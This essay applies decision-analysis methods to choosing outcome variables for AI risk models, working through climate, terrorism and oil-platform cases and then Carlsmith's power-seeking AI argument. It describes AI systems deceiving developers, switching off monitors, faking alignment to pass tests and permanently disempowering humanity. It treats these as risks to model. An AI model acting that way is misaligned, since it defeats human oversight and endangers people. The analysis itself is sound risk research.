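# Choosing the outcome variable for AI risk models

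## Objectives, measures and the three candidate outcomes

An AI risk model is a structured account, often with probabilities, of how artificial intelligence could lead to harm or to a good result. Such models are meant to help companies judge whether a new system is safe to release, and governments decide which dangers to regulate, by giving them a way to compare options whose effects are uncertain. The outcome variable is the final quantity the model produces, which its users compare across options. It might be the yearly cost of AI-assisted cyberattacks, the probability of human extinction, or how good the whole future is likely to be.

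These quantities can rank the same options differently, so someone has to choose among them. The choice depends partly on what people value and partly on which decision the model is meant to inform. Decision analysis, the study of how to make hard choices systematically, has tools for this. The most useful one is to separate what people want for its own sake from what they want because it leads to something else.

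### What goes into a risk model

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) splits risk modelling into two parts. Scenario building lays out the causal steps from a hazard, the source of a risk, to a harm. Risk estimation then attaches a likelihood and a severity to those steps. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes that risk modelling has no universally accepted definition. It only maps pathways from features of an AI system to their eventual effects, without estimating likelihood or severity.

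When a model has numbers, the choice of outcome variable can go almost unnoticed. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which uses AI-enabled cyberattacks as its test case, divides the risk into scenarios and gives each one three kinds of parameter: how often someone starts the sequence of events, how likely the sequence is to take place, and how much harm follows if it does. To take invented numbers, suppose criminals launch 200 attacks of some type a year, 5% succeed, and each success costs 2 million dollars. The expected harm is 200 × 0.05 × 2 million, or 20 million dollars a year. The result is in dollars because the third parameter measures harm in dollars. If the modeller had counted deaths instead, this scenario might have scored close to zero, and an attack on hospital computers that causes little financial damage might have ranked first.

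The fault tree, an older engineering method, shows even more clearly how a risk model depends on the outcome chosen. Nuclear engineers used fault trees extensively in the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 to estimate the probability of catastrophic reactor accidents. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that a fault tree starts from a predefined "top event", such as damage to the reactor core, and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it. The tree leaves out anything that does not lead to the top event. Reactor engineers can specify their failures in advance, but AI failures are much harder to bound because AI systems have general-purpose abilities and operate in open-ended settings. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI nonetheless calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, though Jackson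 and colleagues report that there is no agreement on what that is.

The definition of risk can also influence the choice of outcome. Touzet and colleagues use the usual definition from safety engineering, which combines the probability of a harm with its severity, so a model built on it naturally has a bad outcome as its endpoint. ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and that effect may be good or bad. Touzet and colleagues reject this definition because the standard focuses more on the affairs of organisations than on the safety of society, and because many experts object to counting good surprises as risk. Their choice seems reasonable for a model of cyberattacks, but a model whose outcome is how well the future goes needs something like the broader definition, along with a statement of the objectives. Those objectives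 are hard to settle in advance. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) observes that each objective can imply different priorities, trade-offs and evaluation criteria, and that the choice of objectives is hard to separate from what analysts discover about the risks.

### Ends, means and the question "why?"

Ralph Keeney, a decision analyst whose book *Value-Focused Thinking* came out in 1992, thought his field had neglected where objectives come from. People facing a decision usually list the alternatives and only then ask what is good or bad about each. In *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking*, an article for MIT Sloan Management Review, Keeney calls this habit backward because alternatives matter only as ways of getting what one values, so the values should come first. Analysts have since applied the approach to problems as different as climate policy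 and terrorism.

In *Value-Focused Thinking*, a column for oil and gas engineers that shares its title with his book, Keeney distinguishes fundamental objectives, which are important in themselves, from means objectives, which are important only if they help to achieve a fundamental objective. For example, a pipeline company wants its builders to follow authorised safety procedures because that helps to ensure sound construction, which reduces accidents. Accidents kill people and damage the environment, and for a pipeline decision, avoiding those harms is a fundamental objective. Accidents also interrupt the flow of oil, which raises repair costs and cuts revenue, so a single means objective can serve several ends.

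Keeney records such relations in a means-ends network, a diagram of which means objectives contribute to which others and to the fundamental ones. An objectives hierarchy instead breaks a broad fundamental objective into its parts, as "minimise loss of life" breaks into the lives of workers and the lives of the public. Protecting workers is part of reducing total deaths, whereas good welding is a cause of fewer accidents. The blog post *Techniques for Generating/Eliciting a Hierarchy or Network of Objectives* reports a pair of questions for each diagram from Clemen and Reilly's textbook. People move along the network by asking "Why is that important?" and "How can this objective be achieved?", and up and down the hierarchy by asking "Of what more general objective is this an aspect?" and "What do you mean by that?"

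Scoring options on both fundamental and means objectives can count the same benefit twice. Suppose a planner scores pipeline designs on deaths and accidents, but cares about accidents only because they kill people. A design that prevents an accident gets credit for the accident and again for the lives saved, so it can outscore a design that saves more people in another way, such as through a better evacuation plan. Keeney's rule is to evaluate options only on fundamental objectives. Means objectives are still useful for finding new options and showing how an option would take effect.

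### Carbon monoxide and the width of a frame

A decision frame is the set of available options together with the fundamental objectives used to judge them. In Keeney's example, according to a chapter-by-chapter summary of *Value-Focused Thinking*, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could aim to minimise carbon monoxide emissions from cars, the concentration of the gas in the air, people's exposure to it, or the damage to their health. Each of the first three matters because it affects the next. Low emissions can be a fundamental objective in a decision about engine design, but in a decision about public health they are one means among several.

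An agency with a wider objective needs to consider a wider set of options. Ventilating a road tunnel lowers the concentration of the gas inside without changing emissions. Moving a school away from a busy junction changes neither, but it lowers the children's exposure. Heart disease makes people more vulnerable to the gas, so treating it better reduces the damage at any given exposure. An agency that considers only ways to cut exhaust emissions will miss these options, and adopting health as its objective will do little to change its decision.

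The EPA's carbon monoxide standards limit concentration to 9 parts per million over eight hours and 35 over one hour. The agency decided to retain them in August 2011 (*Carbon Monoxide*, 2013). Keeney complains in the MIT Sloan Management Review article that people who draw up air standards usually think in parts per million, when the public would also mention health, visibility and jobs. The regulators' approach has some merit, because an instrument can measure concentration but not how many heart attacks a city avoided. It can be sensible to write a rule about a means, provided that whoever chose the rule had the end in mind.

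The summary of the book picks out two tests, from a list of nine, for how far up the chain a decision-maker should go. A fundamental objective should be *essential*, which means that the options under consideration affect it. It should also be *controllable*, which means that the frame contains all the ways the decision-maker has of affecting it. Moving up the chain tends to make an objective more essential but less controllable. Low emissions are no longer essential once the options include tunnels and schools, because some of the options don't affect emissions. "The well-being of Americans" is essential but not controllable, because clean air affects it, but so do tax rates, schools and wars, which no decision about air quality contains. In the summary's own example, what a person eats tonight affects their quality of life, but most of what they could do about their quality of life has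 nothing to do with dinner.

Keeney uses the term "strategic objectives" for objectives this broad, which an individual or organisation pursues throughout its existence. People seldom make decisions at that level, but they can use strategic objectives to check whether the objective they chose for a smaller decision is sensible.

### How to measure an objective

An objective such as "protect health" needs an attribute, the scale on which to measure it. Franco and Montibeller (2010), in *Problem Structuring for Multicriteria Decision Analysis Interventions*, illustrate the main types of attribute with the choice of a site for a factory in Brazil. They measured logistics costs in US dollars, a natural attribute because the scale is in general use and everyone interprets it the same way. The availability of skilled labour has no such scale, so they wrote one, called a constructed attribute, with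 labels running from wide availability in the region down to a plant that would have to train all its new employees. The client also cared about getting planning permission, for which they used the number of months an application takes to process. This is a proxy attribute, which measures an objective indirectly through something associated with it.

A scale can contain a moral judgement even when it looks like plain counting. Keeney's example is the objective "minimise the loss of life". An analyst who counts deaths treats the deaths of a ten-year-old and an eighty-year-old as equally bad. One who counts expected years of life lost gets 66 years for the child and 6 for the older person, so preventing the child's death becomes eleven times as important. Both analysts are measuring loss of life, and more data can't show which measure is right.

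People can also give a proxy too much weight, as *Preferences for Proxy Attributes* (Fischer, Damodaran and colleagues, 1987) showed by experiment. Participants weighed options for pollution control, described either by cost and the amount of pollution-related illness or by cost and the level of emissions, a proxy for illness. Once a person has stated how much illness matters and how emissions relate to it, expected utility theory, the standard account of consistent choice under uncertainty, implies how much weight they should give emissions. Almost everyone gave emissions more weight than that, and the error led to substantial losses in a simulated policy decision. The best-fitting explanation was that people relied on their general attitude, roughly "pollution is important", instead of working out how much money a given cut in emissions was worth to them.

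That result comes from pollution research done decades before current AI systems, and the bias may not be the same size for AI. But a similar situation exists in AI safety. Touzet and colleagues note that public attempts to estimate AI risk largely consist of measuring capabilities, or what a system can do in a test. They argue that a capability score is an input to a risk model, not its output. It leaves out who might misuse the system, against which target and by what route. A reader who feels strongly that dangerous capabilities are bad may still react to the score as if it were the harm.

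Keeney and Gregory (2005), in *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives*, ask that an attribute be unambiguous, comprehensive, direct, operational and understandable. The operational requirement is awkward for AI because, as Franco and Montibeller explain it, people must be able to obtain the information in practice and make trade-offs with it. A count of failed safety tests is easy to obtain but is hardly a direct measure of anything people ultimately want. Nobody can observe the value of the next million years, although it is about as direct as a measure can be.

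### Asking "why?" about AI

The same questioning that led from exhaust pipes to heart attacks yields a chain for AI:

fewer misaligned actions → no loss of control → no existential catastrophe → a stable safe state → a good long-run future

The first candidate outcome is misaligned actions, which developers can test for. A misaligned action is one in which an AI system pursues something its developers or users did not intend, for example by deceiving them or switching off a monitor. Some of these actions do immediate damage, but the larger worry is that a sufficiently capable system that acted this way might escape correction altogether. On that view, reducing misaligned actions is a means of preventing that loss of control, and their number is only a rough guide to the risk, because a thousand minor failures may matter less than one at a critical moment. Someone who thinks deception wrongs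 the person deceived, regardless of what follows, also has a reason to treat honest behaviour as an end in itself. A product manager deciding whether to ship an update may reasonably measure only misaligned actions, for the same reason that an engine designer may measure only emissions.

Loss of control means that AI systems act in ways that people can no longer correct or stop. The usual reason for preventing it is that systems with the wrong goals, once beyond correction, could kill everyone or permanently shut humanity out of its own future. If that is the only reason, control is just a means, and handing power to reliably good AI systems would be no loss. Others value self-government for its own sake. They would see a loss even if benevolent machines ran the world on humanity's behalf and people lived comfortably.

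An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The second half covers cases in which people survive, such as a worldwide tyranny that nobody can ever overthrow, or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. A war that killed a billion people would not count if the survivors could rebuild.

Under this definition, the disagreement about control affects the total estimate of existential risk. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of permanently losing control is 10%, that half of such cases end in extinction or something comparably bad, and that AI-assisted biological weapons add a separate 6% chance of catastrophe. If loss of control is a *cause* of existential catastrophe, the total is 5% plus 6%, or 11%. If permanent loss of control already *counts* as a drastic loss of potential, the link belongs in the hierarchy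 and not in the network, and the total is 16%. Two modellers could agree on every fact and still publish different totals. The example also shows why the chain has side branches. A safeguard against biological weapons would not change the result of a model whose outcome is loss of control. But if control is only a means, a fully effective safeguard would remove 6 percentage points of existential risk, compared with 5 for a perfect solution to the control problem.

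Many people would need no reason to avoid an existential catastrophe beyond the fact that extinction would kill everyone they know. Even those who want to justify the objective further have good reason to stop there, because people who share little else can agree on it. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a survey of research directions, argues that people can debate at length what it would mean to align AI with all of humanity, but largely agree that a world humanity could not survive in would be a bad outcome. This agreement is firm on extinction but weaker on the rest of the definition of existential catastrophe. People may disagree about which surviving civilisations have drastically lost their potential, because that depends on what the potential was for.

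Others answer that catastrophe is bad mainly because of everything it would prevent. That answer requires caring about more than the next few decades, so it favours a different outcome, the stable safe state, in which the risk of existential catastrophe is low and stays low. Getting through one dangerous decade is not enough, because even a constant risk of 0.2% a year leaves about an 82% chance of surviving a century and only about a 13.5% chance of surviving a thousand years. Logically, a stable safe state is close to "no existential catastrophe" with the deadline removed, so one can object that it adds no new objective. In practice, the two outcomes lead to different questions. Modellers who set a deadline ask what could go wrong before 2050 or 2100, while those who model stability have to ask which institutions or technologies would keep the risk down afterwards.

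For some people, a stable safe state is the final objective, either because they value security itself or because they think people now alive are entitled to do no more than leave later generations a safe world with its choices still open. Others value safety for what people would do with it. A perfectly safe world could still be cruel or dreary, and it might stay that way through lock-in, an event after which certain values, institutions or holdings of power become effectively permanent. Anyone who counts that as a failure is using a further objective, a good long-run future.

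At this point, asking "why is that important?" leads to no further ends. The hierarchy's question, "What do you mean by that?", still applies, and people answer it differently, naming happiness, freedom, justice, knowledge, or perhaps the welfare of animals or AI systems. Some would reject the objective because they think moral duties are owed to people who exist and not to the future as a whole. The objective also fits Keeney's second test less well than any other in the chain, because a company deciding whether to release a model does affect the long-run future, but its decision frame contains very few of the ways of affecting it.

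### The three candidate outcomes

The last three links of the chain each supply a quantity in which an AI risk model can end.

One candidate outcome is the **probability of existential catastrophe**, usually before a stated date. The modeller has to decide whether to count catastrophes from all causes or only from AI, and whether the probability is conditional on someone building very powerful AI. Options are better the more they lower this probability. This measure treats all existential catastrophes as equally bad and all futures without one as equally good. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed maxipok, a general rule based on this measure, under which altruists should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe.

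**The probability of reaching a stable safe state.** This outcome variable is the probability that the world reaches a condition in which existential risk is low and remains low. The model builder has to specify how low and for how long, for example less than one chance in a million per year for ten thousand years, so this is a constructed attribute. At any given date, the world has suffered a catastrophe, reached the safe state, or done neither and remains exposed. The probabilities of these three positions add up to one. This outcome variable separates the exposed world from the safe one, whereas a model of catastrophe before that date counts both as successes.

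**The expected long-run value.** Long-run value is how good the whole future is, including the part after any catastrophe has been avoided. A model that ends in it reports an average over possible futures, with each future's value weighted by its probability. If *p* is the probability of existential catastrophe, the average splits in two:

expected long-run value = (1 − *p*) × (expected value without a catastrophe) + *p* × (expected value after one)

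The first bracketed value is the conditional value, the expected value of the future given that no existential catastrophe happens. An option can therefore raise the total by lowering *p*, by raising the conditional value, or by making the aftermath of a catastrophe less bad. To get a number, the builder must choose a scale for comparing whole futures and decide whose lives count, whether later lives count for less, and whether some futures are worse than an empty one.

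## How objectives were set for climate, terrorism and oil platforms

Climate analysts faced the difficulty of scoring whole futures before AI modellers did. The IPCC, the United Nations' panel on climate science, points out that the concentration of greenhouse gases in the air matters more than any one year's emissions. Much of the good or harm from a policy therefore falls on later generations. Keeney and McDaniels (2001), in *A Framework to Guide Thinking and Analysis Regarding Climate Change Policies*, started from the premise that nobody can forecast those distant effects, partly because of path dependence, in which early choices determine which later choices are available. Standard policy analysis is of little use here because it relies on predicting the consequences of each option and then valuing them.

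### Climate: twenty years and a position at the end

Keeney and McDaniels proposed a near-term horizon, for example 20 years, and two kinds of objective for North American climate policy. The fundamental objectives cover those years, and the proxy objectives describe the world at the end of them: the state of the climate problem, and society's ability to deal with it. In rough form:

value of a policy ≈ value of what happens in years 0 to 20 + value of the position in year 20

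Similarly, chess players look a few moves ahead and then judge the position, because they can't play out every possible game.

Suppose two policies cost the same and have the same effects on health and jobs over the 20 years. The first cuts emissions quickly with existing technology. The second spends the money on research, which leaves slightly more carbon dioxide in the air in year 20 but halves the price of clean power. An analyst who scores only carbon dioxide will choose the first policy, but may well choose the second if the ability to address the problem is also scored. Keeney and McDaniels particularly stress learning, because a government in year 20 will know more than today's and can change course.

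Under this scheme, someone still has to decide how much cheap clean power is worth compared with a lower concentration, and that depends on what they expect to happen after year 20. People may also give the proxies too much weight, as they did in Fischer and colleagues' pollution experiment. Still, people can argue more usefully about the price of clean power in 20 years than about human welfare in 2200.

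### Terrorism: what a count of deaths leaves out

For terrorism, the main difficulty is that people care about many different things. Keeney and von Winterfeldt (2011) wrote *A Value Model for Evaluating Homeland Security Decisions* to help officials spend a limited budget well. Their value model has four parts: a set of objectives, a metric for each, a utility function that combines the measurements into one score, and value trade-offs, which state how much of one objective is worth giving up for another. They drew on literature reviews, a survey and their experience of building such models. They used the model to assess terrorism risks and the benefits of countermeasures, and to develop an index of attack severity.

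Keeney's *Countering Terrorism*, an essay from the months after the attacks of September 2001, sets out objectives for counterterrorism decisions. For a public warning about threats to California's bridges, it lists deaths, injuries, property damage, disruption, fear and the cost of responding. For other decisions, it adds freedom of movement and civil liberties. The governor who issued the warning had defended it by saying that he would be "kicking myself" if he had kept quiet and something had happened. Keeney objected that a politician's regret matters little compared with the consequences for the public.

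The essay also illustrates the trade-offs with the US Justice Department's decision to let the authorities monitor conversations between some federal prisoners and their lawyers. Keeney supposes that monitoring has a 10% chance of preventing an attack that would kill 50 people, which is 5 expected deaths avoided, and that 1,200 prisoners lose their privacy. If people judge 500 prisoners losing this right to be as bad as one death from terrorism, the loss of privacy counts as 1,200 ÷ 500, or 2.4 deaths, and the monitoring comes out ahead. The break-even point is 240 prisoners per death, so someone who valued the right a little more than twice as highly would reach the opposite conclusion when weighing only these two effects.

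Keeney lists three more effects of the monitoring. It makes 20 million people feel freer to go where they please, makes a million more people willing to fly, and sets a precedent for limiting a legal right. Keeney supposes that the precedent is as bad as 5 million people feeling uncomfortable about moving around, so the gain in freedom outweighs it.

A count of deaths would include only the 5 lives. Monitoring 120,000 prisoners would score as well as monitoring 1,200, although by Keeney's trade-off the larger programme would do as much harm as 240 deaths. An attack that closed a major port and frightened millions of people without killing anyone would also score zero for severity.

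Some people reject this arithmetic because they think certain rights should never be traded. Keeney replies that the values conflict whether or not anyone admits it, so people should make the trade-off deliberately. His argument is partly persuasive, but it is also coherent to treat the confidentiality of legal advice as a fixed limit. Someone who did so would rule out the option before scoring began and accept the extra risk.

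### How many objectives people forget

Everything in a value model depends on its list of objectives, and people are bad at writing one. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked business students to list every objective that mattered to them in an important decision of their own. The students then ticked the objectives relevant to them on a master list of about 30. Finally, they matched the ticked items to their original lists, which separated the objectives they had thought of from those they had only recognised.

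| Study | Decision | Usable participants | Relevant objectives, on average | Thought of unaided | Only recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Choice of business school | 62 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| 2 | Choice of business school | 70 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| 3 | Choice of summer internship | 28 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

In each study, participants missed slightly more than half of their own objectives. In the first, 71% overlooked at least one of their five most important objectives, and 10% overlooked the most important one. In the second, participants ranked their objectives about a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had come up with themselves, and the figures were 79% and 35%.

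In the third study, students had a week to think about a decision they were actually facing. They rated the importance of the objectives they had missed at 6.8 out of 9, compared with 7.4 for the ones they had listed.

People might tick almost anything on a ready-made list. Bond and colleagues guarded against this in the third study by including a bogus objective, mentoring other employees, when they asked for the ratings. It scored only 2.9. They also noticed that participants were generous in matching their own items to the master list, which would make the original lists look more complete than they were. A list might still persuade people to value something new as well as remind them of what they already valued, and the ratings can't fully separate these effects.

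Keeney had seen the same pattern at Seagate, a disc drive maker that was setting up a software company. He interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each, prompted them with categories such as customers and shareholders, and let them revise their lists afterwards. The combined list had 39 specific objectives. The average executive had named 14 of them (36%), and only one had named more than half. The managers agreed that the combined list represented what the company wanted. As Bond and colleagues acknowledge, none of this research tested whether incomplete lists lead to worse decisions, though it would be surprising if they didn't. Pooling lists from people who see a problem differently is an easy way to make them more complete.

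### Twenty-seven oil platforms

California had 27 oil and gas platforms off its southern coast, and the leases required operators to remove them completely once production ended. That would cost more than a billion dollars and destroy the marine life that had grown on the steel. The main alternative, "rigs to reefs", was to cut off each platform 85 feet below the surface and leave the rest as an artificial reef, which would save roughly half the money.

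Henrion, Bernstein and Swamy (2015), in *A Multi-Attribute Decision Analysis for Decommissioning Offshore Oil and Gas Platforms*, describe the model they built for a study that the state had requested. They took an initial list of concerns from the literature and the history of the dispute, then refined it with an advisory committee and outside parties. The final list covered cost, fish production, air and water quality, marine mammals, birds, the sea floor, access to the ocean, and strict compliance with the leases. The model scores each option from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) on every attribute and adds up the results:

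overall score = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ

Here *u* is the score on an attribute and *w* is its weight, and the weights sum to one. Users set the weights by comparing specific changes, such as a fall in cost from 250 million dollars to zero and a fall in sea lion deaths from 20 to none. The change that matters most gets 100 points, and one that matters a fifth as much gets 20. Analysts call these "swing weights". Comparing specific changes guards against the habit of weighting an attribute by how important it seems in general.

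Partial removal did better than complete removal on cost and on nearly every environmental attribute. For Harmony, the largest platform, Henrion and colleagues varied one weight at a time from 0 to 100, and only the weight on strict compliance could reverse the result. Uncertainty about the removal cost had little effect. For each of the 27 platforms, partial removal ranked higher when compliance had no weight, and complete removal ranked higher when compliance had the same weight as cost.

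The dispute was therefore mainly about compliance, which was an odd attribute because complete removal received the full score and partial removal received zero. Giving it weight was close to voting for complete removal. Henrion and colleagues intended it as a proxy for several concerns that were hard to measure, including long-term pollution and the principle that companies should clean up after themselves. The concern about pollution is about consequences and partly overlaps with the scores for water and the sea floor, while the clean-up principle may be a fundamental objective. Local environmental groups also argued that excusing operators from complete removal would encourage more drilling elsewhere, but that effect was outside the decision frame, which included only the existing platforms.

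*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, an essay that recommends similar models for AI, credits the oil platform model with ending a decades-long stalemate. It says that 20 of 22 organisations agreed on the same plan and that the legislature made it law almost unanimously. Henrion and colleagues report a "near consensus" but do not give a count. Lumina, the software company that built the model, writes of "almost all stakeholders" on its page *From controversy to consensus*, and lists Chevron and a sport-fishing group among the study's supporters.

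Accounts from outside the team describe a smaller role for the model. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 2503* (2010), an official summary of the bill, lists seven organisations in support and two against, the Sierra Club and the Environmental Defense Center. It records that the State Assembly passed the bill 73–0 on 2 June 2010. Legal Planet's *California Ocean Science Trust releases study evaluating alternatives* (2010) announced the study's publication on 14 June. Hecht (2010), an environmental lawyer who sat on the study's advisory board, concluded that the report "could not meaningfully inform the lawmaking process", although the bill's supporters seized on its findings.

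Ordinary bargaining explains at least some of the agreement. An oil industry association was one of the bill's original sponsors, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Leaving old drilling-rig pieces in the ocean has big support in Legislature*. The Nature Conservancy, the Monterey Bay Aquarium and two other conservation groups offered their backing in June, on condition that the public's share of the savings rose from half to between 85% and 95%. By late August the bill gave the state 55%, rising in steps to 80% after 2023, and both the Nature Conservancy and the aquarium were listed as supporters. Henrion and colleagues also say that sharing the savings helped produce the consensus. The model did identify what the two sides were really arguing about, but there is little evidence that it changed many minds.

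The law also used a narrower outcome than the model. Before approving partial removal, the state had to find a net benefit to the *marine* environment, which left out air pollution. Henrion and colleagues had estimated that removing Harmony completely would emit 29,400 tons of carbon dioxide and 600 tons of nitrogen oxides. Legislators tried several times to add air quality and greenhouse gases to the test. In *SB 588* (2018), an analysis of one such bill, staff for the Assembly Committee on Natural Resources warned that officials might struggle to decide which impact mattered more, which is the question swing weights are designed to answer.

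Nobody had applied to use the 2010 law by then, and more than thirty opponents, most of them environmental groups, had registered against the 2018 bill. Committee staff also warned that cheaper removal could make new drilling more attractive. In December 2023 the federal regulator recommended completely removing the 23 platforms in federal waters, as Bud's Offshore Energy reported in *Excellent article on BSEE's inexplicable Record of Decision* (2024).

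### What carries over to AI

The easiest lesson to apply to AI is that modellers should collect different people's objectives separately before combining them. An AI company's engineers, a civil liberties lawyer and a biosecurity official would probably each leave out objectives that the others consider obvious. Keeney's prison example also has close parallels in AI policy. A rule that lets a government monitor everyone's use of AI might prevent some attacks, but a model that measures only deaths would not count the loss of privacy.

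The climate framework suggests a way to handle a future that nobody can forecast, and some proposals for AI likewise aim at an intermediate state of the world. But Keeney and McDaniels rely on learning over time, as when a government corrects a poor carbon tax ten years later. No one could correct anything after an existential catastrophe, so any version for AI would need to include preserving the ability to correct mistakes as an objective from the start.

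The builders of the platform model had much better facts to work with. They could estimate cost overruns from 40 earlier removal projects, which ran about 12% over budget on average. Nothing comparable exists for AI systems more capable than people. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* notes that two experts may put the same probability at 15% and 80%, a gap that would be unusual between weather forecasters. If that probability is the chance of catastrophe and a safeguard cuts it by a tenth, one expert expects a reduction of 1.5 percentage points and the other expects 8. In California, disagreement about values mattered far more than uncertainty about costs, but there is no reason to assume the same holds for AI.

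The scoring method needs changes too. A swing weight depends on the distance between the worst and best outcomes, which were roughly clear to everyone for the platforms. For the long-run future, people disagree about both. The far future will get nearly all the weight if a modeller assumes an enormous range, and none if the modeller counts only the next few decades.

Adding up separate scores also assumes that the value of improving one attribute doesn't depend on the others. That was reasonable for sea lions and removal costs, but it fails for survival and the quality of the future, because a better future is worth more when people are more likely to reach it. An improvement in the value of the future given survival counts for 90% of its size if the chance of catastrophe is 10%, but only 20% if the chance is 80%.

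## Models that end in the probability of existential catastrophe

Many AI risk models estimate the probability of survival but not how good the future is afterwards. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, breaks one route to catastrophe into six premises and assigns a probability to each.

The route starts from the idea that power is useful for almost any goal, so an AI system that plans well and has goals its developers did not intend may try to gain and keep power over people. Carlsmith is concerned with systems that are advanced, planning and strategically aware, and calls them APS systems. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as scientific research or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what power over humans would let them do.

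### Six premises about power-seeking AI

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability if the earlier premises are true | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that avoid unintended power-seeking are much harder to build than ones that don't but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
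| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways, doing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Each probability assumes that everything above it in the table has happened. The 40% for premise 5 is therefore the chance of total defeat given that misaligned AI has already done about six times the damage of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith thinks the world might "get its act together" at that point but is far from sure. On premise 3, Carlsmith expects ordinary testing to expose many dangerous systems before release, but also sees ways for one to pass, such as by pretending to be better aligned than it is.

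Carlsmith rounded the product to 5% and warned against relying on it. With low-end and high-end values for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Carlsmith's central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on mood, and by May 2022 it had risen above 10%. The 65% for premise 1 is a forecast from 2021. A reader who now considers that premise true can replace the 65% with 100%, which raises the product to 7.9% if the other probabilities stay the same.

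The method has known biases too. People may set the later probabilities too low because they find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have come true. They also hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so splitting an argument into more steps tends to lower the product. A catastrophe of this kind could happen even if one of the premises were false, so Carlsmith treats the result as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two. As a check, Carlsmith compressed the argument into three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and got 4.6%. This is only slightly reassuring, since the same person chose both sets of numbers.

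### The value judgement in the last premise

The first five premises are about events. Someone alive in 2070 could tell, at least roughly, whether AI systems had taken power from humanity. Judging premise 6 also requires deciding which futures are valuable, because Carlsmith follows the philosopher Toby Ord in defining an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures civilisation could realistically have.

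Suppose three people assign Carlsmith's probabilities to his first five premises, which puts the chance of permanent disempowerment at 5.4%. The first thinks a future that humans do not govern would lose nearly everything that matters, and reports an existential risk of 5.4%. The second thinks there is a 50% chance that the AI systems would build a future as good as one governed by humans, and reports 2.7%. The third puts that chance at 90% and reports about 0.5%. The highest estimate is ten times the lowest, although all three people agree on the probability of every step up to and including the takeover.

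Part of this disagreement is factual, because it depends on what the systems would do with the world. Some people expect very intelligent agents to converge on good objectives because those objectives are right, which Carlsmith doubts. Others suggest that such agents would cooperate for strategic reasons, which Carlsmith finds harder to assess. The rest of the disagreement is about whether human self-government matters for its own sake. Carlsmith objects to humanity being forced to share power with AI before anyone understands what is at stake, but does not claim that humans have a deep right to rule over AI, and allows that sharing power may eventually be the right path.

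The definition is also hard to make precise. If humanity's potential means the best future still open to it, then a permanent tyranny does not destroy it, because the tyrants could always choose to free everyone, however unlikely that is. If potential means the expected value of the future, then learning that the universe is smaller than astronomers thought could qualify as an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith describes both problems in a footnote but does not resolve them.

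A modeller can avoid much of this by stopping one step earlier, at permanent disempowerment. Carlsmith says the probability of disempowerment is less ambiguous than some of the premises leading to it, and *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists disempowerment and existential catastrophe as separate claims. Carlsmith would lose almost nothing by reporting 5.4% for disempowerment and giving premise 6 separately, and readers could then judge for themselves how bad disempowerment would be.

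### How the interactive version handles disagreement

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project turned Carlsmith's argument into a model that anyone can run in a web browser. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* explains how it works. Users set a slider for each premise and compare their result with the estimates of AI safety researchers whom Open Philanthropy had asked to review Carlsmith's report. The reviewers' median estimate is 9.15%. A few reviewers have no estimate because they were reluctant to accept how Carlsmith divided up the problem.

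The reviewers disagreed widely, so the model also represents the spread of their opinions. It fits a probability distribution to their answers on each premise, then repeatedly draws one value from each of the six distributions and multiplies the values together. The resulting distribution implies that about 10% of experts would put the risk of catastrophe above 17%, and about 5% above 27%.

Summarising such a range can easily mislead. Suppose an argument has two premises, and for each premise half of the experts say 10% and half say 90%. If the answers are independent, the four equally likely products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%, with a median of 9% and a mean of 25%. If every expert gave both premises 50%, the median and mean would both be 25%, so the disagreement lowers only the median. The pseudonymous writer Froolow added uncertainty of this kind to Carlsmith's premises and reported a lower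 risk. With Carlsmith's numbers, the median in the interactive model falls from 5% to about 0.75% as the uncertainty grows, while the mean barely changes. If the modeller instead assumes that catastrophe will happen unless six things go right, uncertainty raises the median risk.

The mean is the right figure for a decision based on expected outcomes, as the essay explains, so 9.15% is an awkward headline because it is a median. The essay also shows a fitted curve on which half of experts' estimates would fall below 1%. This is far from the reviewers' actual median, probably in part because the model draws the six answers independently. A reviewer who is pessimistic about one premise is likely to be pessimistic about others.

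The model treats disagreement about values the same way as disagreement about facts. When two experts disagree about whether APS systems will be affordable by 2070, averaging their probabilities is reasonable because events will eventually show who was closer. But suppose one person gives premise 6 a probability of 95% and another gives it 50%, purely because the second cares less about who is in charge. The average, 72.5%, describes neither person's values, and no discovery would show which of them was closer. It would be better to run the model twice, once with each probability. Nearly all the reviewers put premise 6 close to 100%, so the problem hardly arose, but they were specialists in AI risk, and a broader panel might well disagree.

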